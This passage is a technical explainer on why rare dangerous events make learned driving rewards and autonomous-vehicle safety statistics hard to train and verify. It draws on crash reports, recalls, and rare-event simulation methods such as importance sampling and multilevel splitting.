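Wrong labels do the most harm when a dataset has few examples of a scene, and real recordings contain few dangerous scenes because people mostly drive safely. A learned reward model predicts scores from examples, so it has to infer the penalty for a collision from whatever crashes and near-misses are in its training data, whereas a hand-written formula penalises collisions even without recorded examples.

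In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe nuScenes, NAVSIM and the CARLA-based benchmark Bench2Drive as mostly safe, uneventful driving. They consider this data good enough for teaching a policy to imitate human drivers, but poor for teaching a model to recognise bad driving.

### A crash barely changes the training loss

Training adjusts a reward model to reduce its loss, typically the average squared difference between predicted and correct scores. Take a million frames, ten of them dangerous. The correct score in those ten is −0.32, the earlier invented value for driving at 8 m/s towards a pedestrian 20 m away, but the model predicts +0.80. Together the ten mistakes add

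$$\frac{10 \times 1.12^2}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000125$$

to the loss. An error of just 0.0035 in every ordinary frame would add the same amount. Training therefore gains as much from polishing the third decimal place on empty roads as from correcting every dangerous frame. A test set with the same mix of frames would not expose the problem either, since its average error would be almost the same with or without the ten mistakes.

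Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity also makes it hard for training to find the right correction. (A shorter version appeared in the journal *Nature Communications* in 2024.) Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, and each step follows a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. The training program estimates the gradient by averaging the contributions $X_i$ of $n$ sampled frames. Liu and Feng divide all frames into a normal set, whose contributions average zero, and a rare set $B$, which supplies the entire useful signal. They then compare two estimates:

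$$\hat\mu_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i, \qquad \hat\mu_{\text{rare}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\,\mathbb{1}_B(X_i).$$

The second counts every normal frame as zero. Both have the correct average $\mu$, but the normal frames add noise to the first. Let $\rho$ be the share of frames in $B$, and assume that contributions have the same average square inside and outside $B$. Then

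$$n\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{rare}}) = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mu^2 \ \le\ \rho\left(\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \mu^2\right) = \rho\, n\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_{\text{all}}).$$

The variance of the ordinary estimate is therefore at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of the other estimate. Liu and Feng give one in a million as an example value of $\rho$, which makes the factor a million.

In a simple case, every dangerous frame contributes exactly 1, and the normal frames contribute random values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true gradient is then $\rho$. The table shows how many frames it takes for the noise in the estimate to be no larger than the gradient. The times assume ten frames per second.

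| Share of dangerous frames | Averaging all frames | Counting only dangerous frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 (17 minutes) | 100 (10 seconds) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million (28 hours) | 1,000 (under 2 minutes) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 billion (32 years) | 100,000 (3 hours) |

If danger is ten times rarer, the recording must be 100 times longer in the first case and ten times longer in the second. The noise hardly changes but the gradient shrinks, so the variance grows relative to the gradient.

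The factor $1/\rho$ is probably too high for much of training. Liu and Feng justify the equal-size assumption mainly for the start of training, when a network's parameters are still random. But the contributions of normal frames average zero only once the network has roughly fitted those frames, and by then each contribution should be smaller too. If their standard deviation falls to 0.01, the number in the last row of the table drops from 10 billion frames to about 1.1 million, which is still eleven times as many as when only dangerous frames count.

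A model needs both crashes and near-misses, in which the driver avoided the collision, to learn which actions deserve the better score. Only part of a crash recording belongs in $B$, because the minutes before anything went wrong may contain no useful information.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose a detector flags dangerous frames and each flag subtracts a point from the reward. One frame in 100,000 is dangerous. The detector catches 90 per cent of those (its recall, $R$) and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of safe frames (its false-alarm rate, $F$). Ten million frames then contain 100 dangerous ones, of which it flags 90, and it also flags about 10,000 safe ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

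$$\frac{\rho R}{\rho R + (1-\rho) F} = \frac{90}{90 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%.$$

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0009 per cent, about one safe frame in 111,000.

False alarms that occur at random only add noise to the reward, but a learner can earn more by avoiding those that depend on how it drives. In this example, a driving style that triggers 1 per cent fewer false alarms saves 100 points, while one that avoids every real danger saves only 90. If the detector tends to mistake the shadows under bridges for obstacles, the policy has a stronger incentive to change how it drives under bridges than to protect pedestrians.

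A designer could require an alarm in three consecutive frames before applying the penalty. If errors in successive frames were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate to one in a billion but also lower recall to 73 per cent. But a poster of a pedestrian can trigger the same false alarm in every frame. Waiting for confirmation also delays the response, which matters if the same detector controls the brakes.

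Uber's engineers accepted such a delay in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Neither its accident report nor the recall reports below show that the software was trained with a learned reward, so these cases are evidence about perception and unusual situations on real roads rather than about reward learning.

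The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its lidar, a laser scanner, kept producing new labels for her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
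| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Each time its label for her changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. A reward that penalised speed only when another road user's predicted path met the car's would have applied no penalty for the first four seconds.

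The car had enough distance to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 m away, and at about 45 mph it needed roughly 42 m to stop within the software's braking limits.

The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this pause because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The pause was meant to let the software check the hazard or the human operator take over, but the software did not alert the operator until the pause ended. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and began steering 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight and safety culture, so the labels were only part of the cause. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

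### When both models fail on the same object

A designer might combine a mask-based penalty with a learned score computed directly from the camera image, so that one can catch what the other misses. This works poorly for an unusual object, such as a ladder on the road, because the reward model has few examples of it and the segmentation model is also more likely to mislabel it, judging by the tests on unknown objects.

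In this invented example, 1 per cent of hazards are unusual, and the two models fail independently of each other within each column:

| | Ordinary hazards (99%) | Unusual hazards (1%) | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation model misses it | 1% | 50% | 1.49% |
| Reward model misses it | 1% | 50% | 1.49% |
| Both miss it | 0.01% | 25% | 0.26% |

Multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.022 per cent, or one hazard in 4,500. The actual figure is one in 385, almost twelve times as high, and unusual hazards account for 96 per cent of the cases. If $a$ and $b$ are the two miss rates, which vary with the type of hazard, then

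$$\mathbb{E}[ab] = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b] + \operatorname{Cov}(a, b).$$

Multiplying the averages leaves out the covariance, which is positive whenever the same hazards are hard for both models. They would probably fail together even more often if they shared an underlying vision network.

If the reward model instead receives only the mask, either mistake is enough to hide the hazard. With the same numbers, the reward fails on 2.7 per cent of all hazards, slightly less than the 3.0 per cent that the overall rates would suggest, but on 75 per cent of the unusual hazards.

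Vision errors can also corrupt the few training examples of rare events. Suppose ten frames show a car driving at 8 m/s towards an unusual obstacle, and the program that computes the training scores misses the obstacle in five of them. Those five frames get an incorrect score of +0.80, while the other five get the correct score of −0.32. If the reward model cannot distinguish the frames, it minimizes squared error by predicting the average score, +0.24, and so learns to reward driving at the obstacle.

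On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. The company recalled the software in 672 vehicles, which in practice meant updating it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), such a collision required four conditions at once:

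- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

Waymo did not define the damage score, but it presumably estimated how harmful a collision would be. If so, the software may have detected the pole but rated hitting it as fairly harmless.

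If each of the four conditions held independently in one situation in 100, all four would coincide in one situation in 100 million. But they are not independent in an alley, where poles can stand in the roadway, there may be no kerb to map, a car pulling over heads for the edge, and often nobody else is around. The map and the perception system were separate safeguards, but both could fail at the same pole.

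### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Other collisions of this kind involved gates and chains across the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and mentions 16 collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, but did not say how many resulted from each problem.

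On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) states that the software might not detect heavy smoke and that the company had found no other similar event. The recall covered 105 vehicles.

Failures of the same kind can also cluster. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 times its cars entered motorway construction zones, one on 11 April 2026, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. In the April cases the cars did not recognise signs closing the ramps. In May they drove between cones because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Random errors would be unlikely to fall on only three days, but cars running the same software share its faults. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

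Other recalls look similar but involved errors that better labels would not have prevented. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that entered a flooded road in April 2026 had detected the water and slowed down but did not stop. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the error to an overconfident prediction of what another vehicle would do. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing. A software update had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, so they sometimes wrongly concluded that they were blocking the bus. The school-bus repair may not have worked, since Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents behind a new NHTSA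 inquiry happened after it.

### Manufacturing bad driving

Waiting for rare failures on the road is slow and dangerous, so some researchers produce bad driving on purpose. *RELACS*, by Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues (2025), trains a reward model on counterfactual examples from the CARLA simulator, which show what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. Their dataset, COCA, contains expert driving and drives in which the car goes left, right or straight regardless of the route, or does not brake.

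The reward model compresses a short video with an existing video encoder. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then predicts several quantities, including a penalty for infractions, the value of the car's situation and the distance covered. The model derives a single reward from these. It can also identify the type of infraction, such as a collision with a vehicle. The training scores come from the simulator, but the finished model needs only video.

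Çakar and colleagues compared it with two reward methods based on video-prediction models, Vista and VIPER, which rate driving by how well the model can predict the video. Such a score can confuse unusual with dangerous. On driving videos from YouTube, the average scores were:

| Method | Expert driving | Near crash | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELACS | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Vista | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
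| VIPER | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

RELACS clearly separates crashes from good driving on real video, although its training crashes were simulated. It separates near-misses from good driving much less, by 0.10 on average. YouTube videos have no correct scores, so the right size of that gap is unknown, but Liu and Feng consider near-misses essential examples alongside crashes.

On the simulated test set, the model gave an average score of 0.37 to videos whose correct score was between 0 and 0.2, which is at least 0.17 too high. Videos with a correct score between 0.8 and 1 received 0.89 on average. The model therefore rates the worst driving as safer than it is. It still ranks the videos fairly well, and its scores have a correlation of 0.80 with the correct ones.

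Its average score was 0.92 on nuScenes, a dataset of ordinary driving, so it does not seem to score normal driving low in general. But it could have that average and still raise a false alarm in one frame in a thousand, which was enough in the earlier calculation for false alarms to far outnumber true ones. Çakar and colleagues tested only the scores and report no policy trained on them. A learner that searches for high rewards might find kinds of bad driving that COCA does not contain.

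Relying on a simulator is hard to avoid. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that a real drive has only one outcome, and nobody can replay the same moment with a different action. That study also used CARLA, rerunning each scene with the car's timing changed. The other road user followed a fixed script in every run, so they could not react to the change.

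Chen and colleagues instead start from real images, pairing each recorded NAVSIM frame with alternative paths for the car, some from a planner and some from a library of recorded movements. A simulator checks each path for collisions and for leaving the road, and a large vision-language model labels whether it breaks traffic rules. Their reward model learns to predict these scores from the front camera image and the path. On the benchmark they built, its collision-safety predictions were correct in 80.6 per cent of cases, compared with 64.2 per cent for the best general-purpose model they tested. This figure does not separate missed collisions from false alarms.

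They also used the reward to train a policy, which then drove in CARLA. The policy's driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4, while training with the exact rule-based reward raised it to 55.0, so the learned reward produced about three quarters of the exact reward's improvement. The ride-comfort score fell from 42.9 to 19.2 with the learned reward and to 14.8 with the exact one. These results are good evidence that manufactured mistakes can make a learned reward useful.

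DriveReward and COCA both add bad driving rather than unusual objects. A dangerous example in DriveReward is an ordinary recorded street with a bad path through it, and everything on the road in COCA comes from CARLA's library. A reward model trained on either dataset can learn that driving into a parked car is bad, but neither dataset has examples of a chain across an alley or smoke hiding a fire engine. The model's vision network is also likely to misread such scenes.

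## Why rare failures are hard to count

Rare failures make a driving policy hard to test as well as hard to train. A policy that fails at one crossing in a million and one that fails at one in 100,000 will both usually pass a test of 10,000 crossings, even though the second fails ten times as often. To tell them apart, engineers need either far more test driving or a way to make failures more frequent in testing while still being able to estimate their true rate.

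### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car passes $n$ crossings without a failure, and treat each crossing as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of failure $p$. The chance of a clean record is then $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

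Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean crossings, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. According to the article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate at the time, and required 95 per cent confidence. The rule of three, with the unrounded value 2.996, gives

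$$n = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about twelve and a half years. One death along the way would raise the target to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than setting an upper limit on it. An estimate within 20 per cent of the true value, at the same confidence, requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the benchmark rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale. Paddock said at the time that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions, Automotive Fleet reported.

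Waymo had driven 27 times that distance by June 2026, or 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares its crash count with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
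| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| With any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| With an injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 |

The gap between 3 and 58 is too large to plausibly be chance, but three crashes are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying average runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance, a fourteenfold range.

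The first row includes fatal crashes, but Waymo does not compare them separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number over Waymo's distance is about three. Even a record without any deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles. (The national rate also covers motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas, so it is only a rough yardstick.)

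Such a bound applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. None of the five areas has much snow, so the data provide no useful bound for driving in snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised a similar point about the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo evaluates each new software version before release, but it also pools the results of successive versions. If ten versions had each driven a tenth of the distance, a clean record for one version would give a bound ten times as high as a clean record for the whole fleet.

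### A hundred million simulated runs

Simulation is safer and cheaper than road testing, but rare failures remain rare in a realistic simulator. The plain method, called Monte Carlo simulation, draws $N$ random scenes from a model of ordinary traffic and counts the share in which the car fails. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, show why this takes so long. The typical error, as a fraction of the true probability $p$, is

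$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{1}{p\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a failure that occurs once in a million runs and an error of 10 per cent, $N$ is 100 million. That many runs produce about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. The formula uses one standard error, so the estimate is within 10 per cent of the true rate about two-thirds of the time. Being that close 95 per cent of the time takes about 384 million runs.

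At one minute each, 100 million runs amount to 190 years of driving. The simulator that O'Kelly and colleagues built ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, so 100 processors would need at least three weeks, and engineers would have to start again after a software update. Including perception would take longer, because simulations ran about 15 times slower when the policy used rendered camera images.

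### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulator. Each failure counts not as 1 but as the ratio of the two:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}_{\text{fail}}(x_i)\, w(x_i), \qquad w(x_i) = \frac{p_0(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

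As an invented example, let a pedestrian step out from behind a van at one crossing in 10,000, and let the car hit the pedestrian in 1 per cent of those cases. The true failure rate is one in a million. An engineer changes the simulator so that a pedestrian steps out in half of all runs, which is 5,000 times too often. Every run with a pedestrian therefore gets the weight

$$w = \frac{0.0001}{0.5} = 0.0002.$$

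In 20,000 runs, a pedestrian steps out in about 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in about 100 of those. The estimated collision probability per run is $100 \times 0.0002 / 20{,}000$, or one in a million, with a typical error of 10 per cent. Plain simulation would need 100 million runs for the same precision.

The example works so well because the engineer already knew which situation was dangerous. The best simulator would generate only failures, each in proportion to its ordinary probability. Every run would then have a weight equal to $p$, so a single run would give the exact answer. But building that simulator requires knowing $p$, so practical methods approximate the simulator instead.

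O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find a good $q$. The method simulates a batch of scenes, selects the most dangerous few per cent, shifts the simulator towards similar scenes, and repeats. After the search, they stopped adjusting the simulator and computed the weighted estimate from a new batch of runs.

They tested it on a simulated 2 km stretch of the I-80 motorway in California, with the tested car and five others whose drivers they had trained to imitate recorded human traffic. The search could change the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, along with 404 parameters of the drivers' behaviour. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision, the time left before impact at the current speeds, fell below a chosen threshold. They tested one policy that drove mainly by lidar and another that also received rendered camera images.

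The search favoured scenarios that boxed in the tested car and made the cars behind it 20 per cent faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. For the lidar policy at the strictest threshold, 0.14 seconds, 100,000 plain runs produced two events, giving an estimate of 20 per million with a standard error of 14. The same number of runs with importance sampling gave 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9. Plain simulation would need about two and a half times as many runs to match that precision. At the loosest threshold, importance sampling was no more precise than plain simulation.

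*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) reports a much larger speed-up over plain simulation, of the order of 10,000, on a simpler problem. One car cuts in ahead of another, and only the gap and the cutting-in car's speed vary. The paper models human drivers as imperfect decision-makers who differ in how much weight they give to keeping a safe distance, leaving enough time to react, and making progress. The search first looks for the type of driver most likely to cause a dangerous event, such as one who cuts in fast and close, and then refines the driver's settings within that type. The search covers only two dimensions, compared with about 500 for O'Kelly and colleagues, and the tested car follows a simple car-following formula, with no vision model that might fail in unforeseen ways.

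A simulator can also change the traffic during a run, for example by making another car brake at a bad moment. The weight of the run is then the product of the weights of its steps. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that learns these changes while it runs. In a small grid world with moving lava, where the agent failed about 0.4 per cent of the time, the method needed 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain simulation. Its episodes were longer, so the number of simulated steps fell by a smaller factor, about nine. Over a long drive, the product of many weights can become extremely large or small, and a few runs may then determine the whole estimate.

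### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting keeps the traffic model unchanged and spends more simulation on runs that have already come close to failure. An engineer defines a series of levels, such as ever smaller gaps between a moving car and a pedestrian, with contact as the last. A batch of runs starts in ordinary traffic. When a run reaches the first level, the program saves the state of the simulation and launches several copies from there, each with new random events. It does the same at every later level. The probability of failure is the product of the shares that get from one level to the next:

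$$p = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots P(L_K \mid L_{K-1}).$$

With six levels and a one-in-ten chance of reaching each from the one before, the product is one in a million, but no stage has to measure anything rarer than one in ten. If the runs at each level were independent, the error of the product would be roughly

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{6 \times 0.9}{0.1\,N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of runs per level. An error of 10 per cent takes 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in all. The real number is higher, because copies of the same run resemble each other.

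The copies also need some randomness after they are made, or they will all end the same way. The levels must also rise before the failure occurs. A car approaching a pedestrian at normal speed has the same distance-based level at 20 m whether or not its vision model is about to stop detecting the pedestrian, so levels that measure only distance may not select the runs in which the vision model fails.

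### Where the estimates break down

Sarkar and Czarnecki note that importance sampling is correct on average only if the altered simulator can produce every scene in which the car would fail. It works almost as badly when the simulator can produce a failure but hardly ever does. Suppose the car in the pedestrian example also drives into fallen ladders, and a ladder lies on the road at one crossing in a million. The true failure rate is then two in a million. The engineer doesn't know about the ladder problem, and so makes pedestrians more common but leaves ladders as rare as before.

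In about 98 of every 100 studies of 20,000 runs, no ladder appears. The estimate is then one in a million, half the true rate, yet the calculated error is only 10 per cent. In about one study in 100, a ladder appears without a pedestrian. That run has a weight of about 2, which adds 100 in a million to the estimate and makes it about fifty times too high. In the remaining study, a ladder and a pedestrian appear together, but the run's weight is too small for the ladder to affect the estimate. The average over many studies is correct, but an engineer who runs one study will almost certainly get an answer that is too low.

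Importance sampling may have somewhat underestimated failure probabilities in the published I-80 results. O'Kelly and colleagues estimated eight probabilities with and without it, and seven were lower with it. For the vision-based policy at a threshold of 0.24 seconds, the estimates were 190 per million with importance sampling and 432 per million without, about 2.5 standard errors apart. The eight comparisons overlap, because a run that counts at a strict threshold also counts at a looser one, so the pattern could still be chance. But a search that rarely samples some kinds of dangerous scene would tend to give low estimates, and missing those scenes also makes the calculated error look smaller.

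The weights depend on the traffic model too. If real pedestrians step out at one crossing in 1,000 but the model assumes one in 10,000, every weight in the example is ten times too small, and so is the estimate. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error. Sarkar and Czarnecki point out that the recordings used to build traffic models often contain only typical behaviour, so the models are least reliable for the behaviour that causes crashes. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their probabilities are meaningful only if the traffic model is sound, but argue that a search with a faulty model can still find dangerous scenes. Those scenes are useful for debugging but don't provide a failure rate.

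The definition of a failure can affect which failures a search finds. The I-80 study measured the time to collision from the centre of the tested car. A car's sides are closer to its centre than its bumpers are, so sideswipes got the lowest values, and many of the dangerous events the study found were sideswipes.

Testing perception this way is also less reliable because the images come from a graphics engine. If the vision model misses a pedestrian in 1 per cent of real camera images at dusk but only 0.1 per cent of rendered ones, the simulation will underestimate that failure tenfold, whatever the sampling method. The I-80 search could move cars into awkward positions, but it could not vary the light or weather to find the glare or shadow that hides a car. Some tests therefore inject vision errors directly, which requires knowing how often such errors occur and in what pattern.

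Vision errors also persist from frame to frame, so frames are not independent trials. Say a vision model correctly labels the pedestrian in all of a million test frames, and these come from 20,000 encounters of 50 frames each. Treating the frames as independent gives an upper bound of three misses per million. But if the model tends to miss a person for a whole encounter or not at all, the test contains only 20,000 trials, and the bound is 150 per million. For cases in between, statisticians use the effective number of trials,

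$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per encounter and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same encounter. With $\rho = 0.5$, the million frames are worth about 39,000 independent ones.

Separate encounters can also share a cause. Waymo cars entered motorway construction zones 13 times in 2026, but on only three days. If the 13 entries were independent, the statistical error in their rate would be about 28 per cent, but it rises to about 58 per cent if each day was a single event involving several cars.

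### When one vision model scores and counts

So far the tester has always known whether a failure happened. Testers can check a simulator's record, and a serious crash on a public road rarely goes unnoticed. Developers who train on ordinary recordings can rely on neither, so they may count near-misses instead, and the obvious way is to use the vision model that already computes the reward. If that model misses a pedestrian, the reward contains no penalty for driving too close and the safety statistics omit the near-miss.

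If the model misses a share $m$ of dangerous events, it counts only $1-m$ of them, and the rule of three becomes

$$p \le \frac{3}{(1-m)\,n}.$$

When $m$ is 70 per cent, a clean record over $n$ trials gives a bound of $10/n$. If the model never recognises a certain kind of hazard, a clean record gives no bound for that kind.

Traffic researchers can correct for undercounted crashes when they have other sources from which to estimate the undercount. NHTSA used insurance data and a national telephone survey to estimate that American drivers do not report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo uses this estimate to adjust its human benchmark for crashes with any injury, which raises the police figures by nearly half, but it does not adjust the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments. No similar survey can estimate how many pedestrians a recorded car passed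 too closely and its vision model missed.

Training can also change the share of dangerous events that the vision model misses. Suppose that in a test before training, a policy passes dangerously close to pedestrians 1,000 times. The model misses 10 per cent of these passes, so the developers count 900. Training then rewards the policy for driving where the model misses people. Afterwards, the policy makes 1,500 dangerous passes, but the model misses 70 per cent of them, so the developers count 450. They would report that training had halved the number of dangerous passes, although the number had risen by half. In the robot-arm experiment described earlier, Gumbsch and colleagues could see that the rising reward was false only because their simulator recorded success separately.

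A second vision model can help with the counting, provided that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the size of an animal population, and they solve it by catching animals twice. If one model finds $n_1$ events, the other finds $n_2$, and both find $n_{12}$ of the same ones, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}}.$$

The formula assumes that an event one model misses is no harder than average for the other. If both models tend to miss the same events, the formula gives too low a count. In the earlier example, where each model missed half of all unusual hazards and 1 per cent of ordinary ones, 26 out of 10,000 hazards escape both models, but the formula would put the number at about two. People could instead check a random sample of the frames in which neither model found anything, which would be slower but would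 not rely on the models to detect hazards.

### Collections of unusual scenes

Another approach is to gather difficult scenes into a fixed test instead of measuring frequency. WOD-E2E, a dataset Waymo published in 2025, contains recordings of unusual road situations from the company's cars. A system receives the camera images and proposes a path for the next few seconds. Human raters have already scored up to three possible paths for each scene, and the system's rater feedback score depends on how close its path is to those paths.

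*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring, which compares positions at only two moments, three and five seconds ahead. A path close enough to a rated path at those moments gets that path's score, and the score falls as the distance grows. If several rated paths are near, the best match counts. The human driver's actual path scores 8.13 out of 10, so the raters often saw room for improvement.

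This makes the score a reward based on human judgement, which does not rely on a vision model to detect danger. Lu and colleagues trained policies directly on the rater score and found that a policy can still exploit it in two ways. Its path can wander between the two checked moments, and it can learn to aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to match. For training, they therefore checked the path at every second and replaced the best match with an average that gives more weight to the paths the raters preferred. They kept the standard score for evaluation.

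DIAL, the system built by Lu and colleagues, generates paths for eight intentions, such as turning, braking or changing lanes, so that the learner has real alternatives to compare. They used 338 of the 438 rated validation scenes for training and the other 100 for testing. On the test scenes, DIAL's score rose from about 7.7 to 8.21, while the best of four rival systems reached 7.71. DIAL's final score is slightly above the human driver's 8.13, but the comparison favors DIAL because they picked the training checkpoint that did best on the same 100 scenes.

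A dangerous path can also have little effect on an average score. Losing four points in one scene out of 100 lowers the average by 0.04, and DIAL's lead over the human driver is only 0.08. A test of 100 scenes is too small to rule out even fairly frequent failures. By the rule of three, a system that handled all 100 safely could still fail in 3 per cent of similar scenes.

A larger collection would tighten that bound but would still not give a failure rate for the road. In importance sampling terms, the curators chose a distribution $q(x)$ with many difficult scenes, and nobody has published the weights needed to correct for that choice. To convert the results into failures per mile, a tester would need to know how many miles an ordinary car drives between scenes of each kind.

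Unless scenes are weighted by how often they occur on real roads, even a ranking of systems holds only for the mixture of scenes in the test. Suppose half the test scenes are construction zones and half have objects on the road. System A fails in 10 per cent of the construction zones and 1 per cent of the scenes with objects, while system B fails in 4 per cent and 9 per cent. A ranks higher, with an average failure rate of 5.5 per cent against 6.5 per cent for B. But if construction zones are 99 times as common as objects on real roads, A fails in 9.9 per cent of these scenes overall and B in 4.1 per cent.

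## Testing a reward for perception failures

Waiting for vision errors to occur by chance is slow, so researchers also create them by damaging a mask or sampling mistakes from a statistical model, then measure what changes. A complete test of a perception-based reward would trace such an error from the mask to the reward, then to the trained policy, and finally to the number of collisions. Most published tests cover only some of these steps. Several put the error into the policy's input and leave the reward unchanged, so they show how a trained policy performs with faulty masks, but not what it would have learned from a faulty reward.

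### Damaging the mask

The most systematic test of mask noise comes from indoor robotics. Flor-Rodríguez-Rabadán, Gutiérrez-Álvarez and colleagues (2025), in *SEMNAV*, trained a simulated robot to search homes for an object such as a chair or a toilet. The robot's policy imitates 77,000 recorded human searches, so training involved no reward. It receives a mask with 40 classes and an ordinary colour image. The researchers damaged only the mask, in three ways:

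- Boundary noise made the outlines jagged and shifted them from frame to frame.
- Category noise gave each class a 10 per cent chance of becoming another class. All its pixels changed together, so every chair in view might become a table.
- Patch noise scattered small areas of wrong labels over the image.

They ran 2,000 searches for each version.

| Noise in the mask | Successful searches (%) | Average collisions |
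|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 38.5 |
| Boundary | 74.5 | 38.6 |
| Category | 73.3 | 40.7 |
| Patches | 69.0 | 44.2 |
| All three | 64.1 | 48.5 |

If the runs were independent, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Chance could therefore explain the loss from boundary noise but not the loss from patches. All three kinds of noise together lowered the success rate by 12.2 points, and their separate losses add up to 11.9, so combining them added little further loss.

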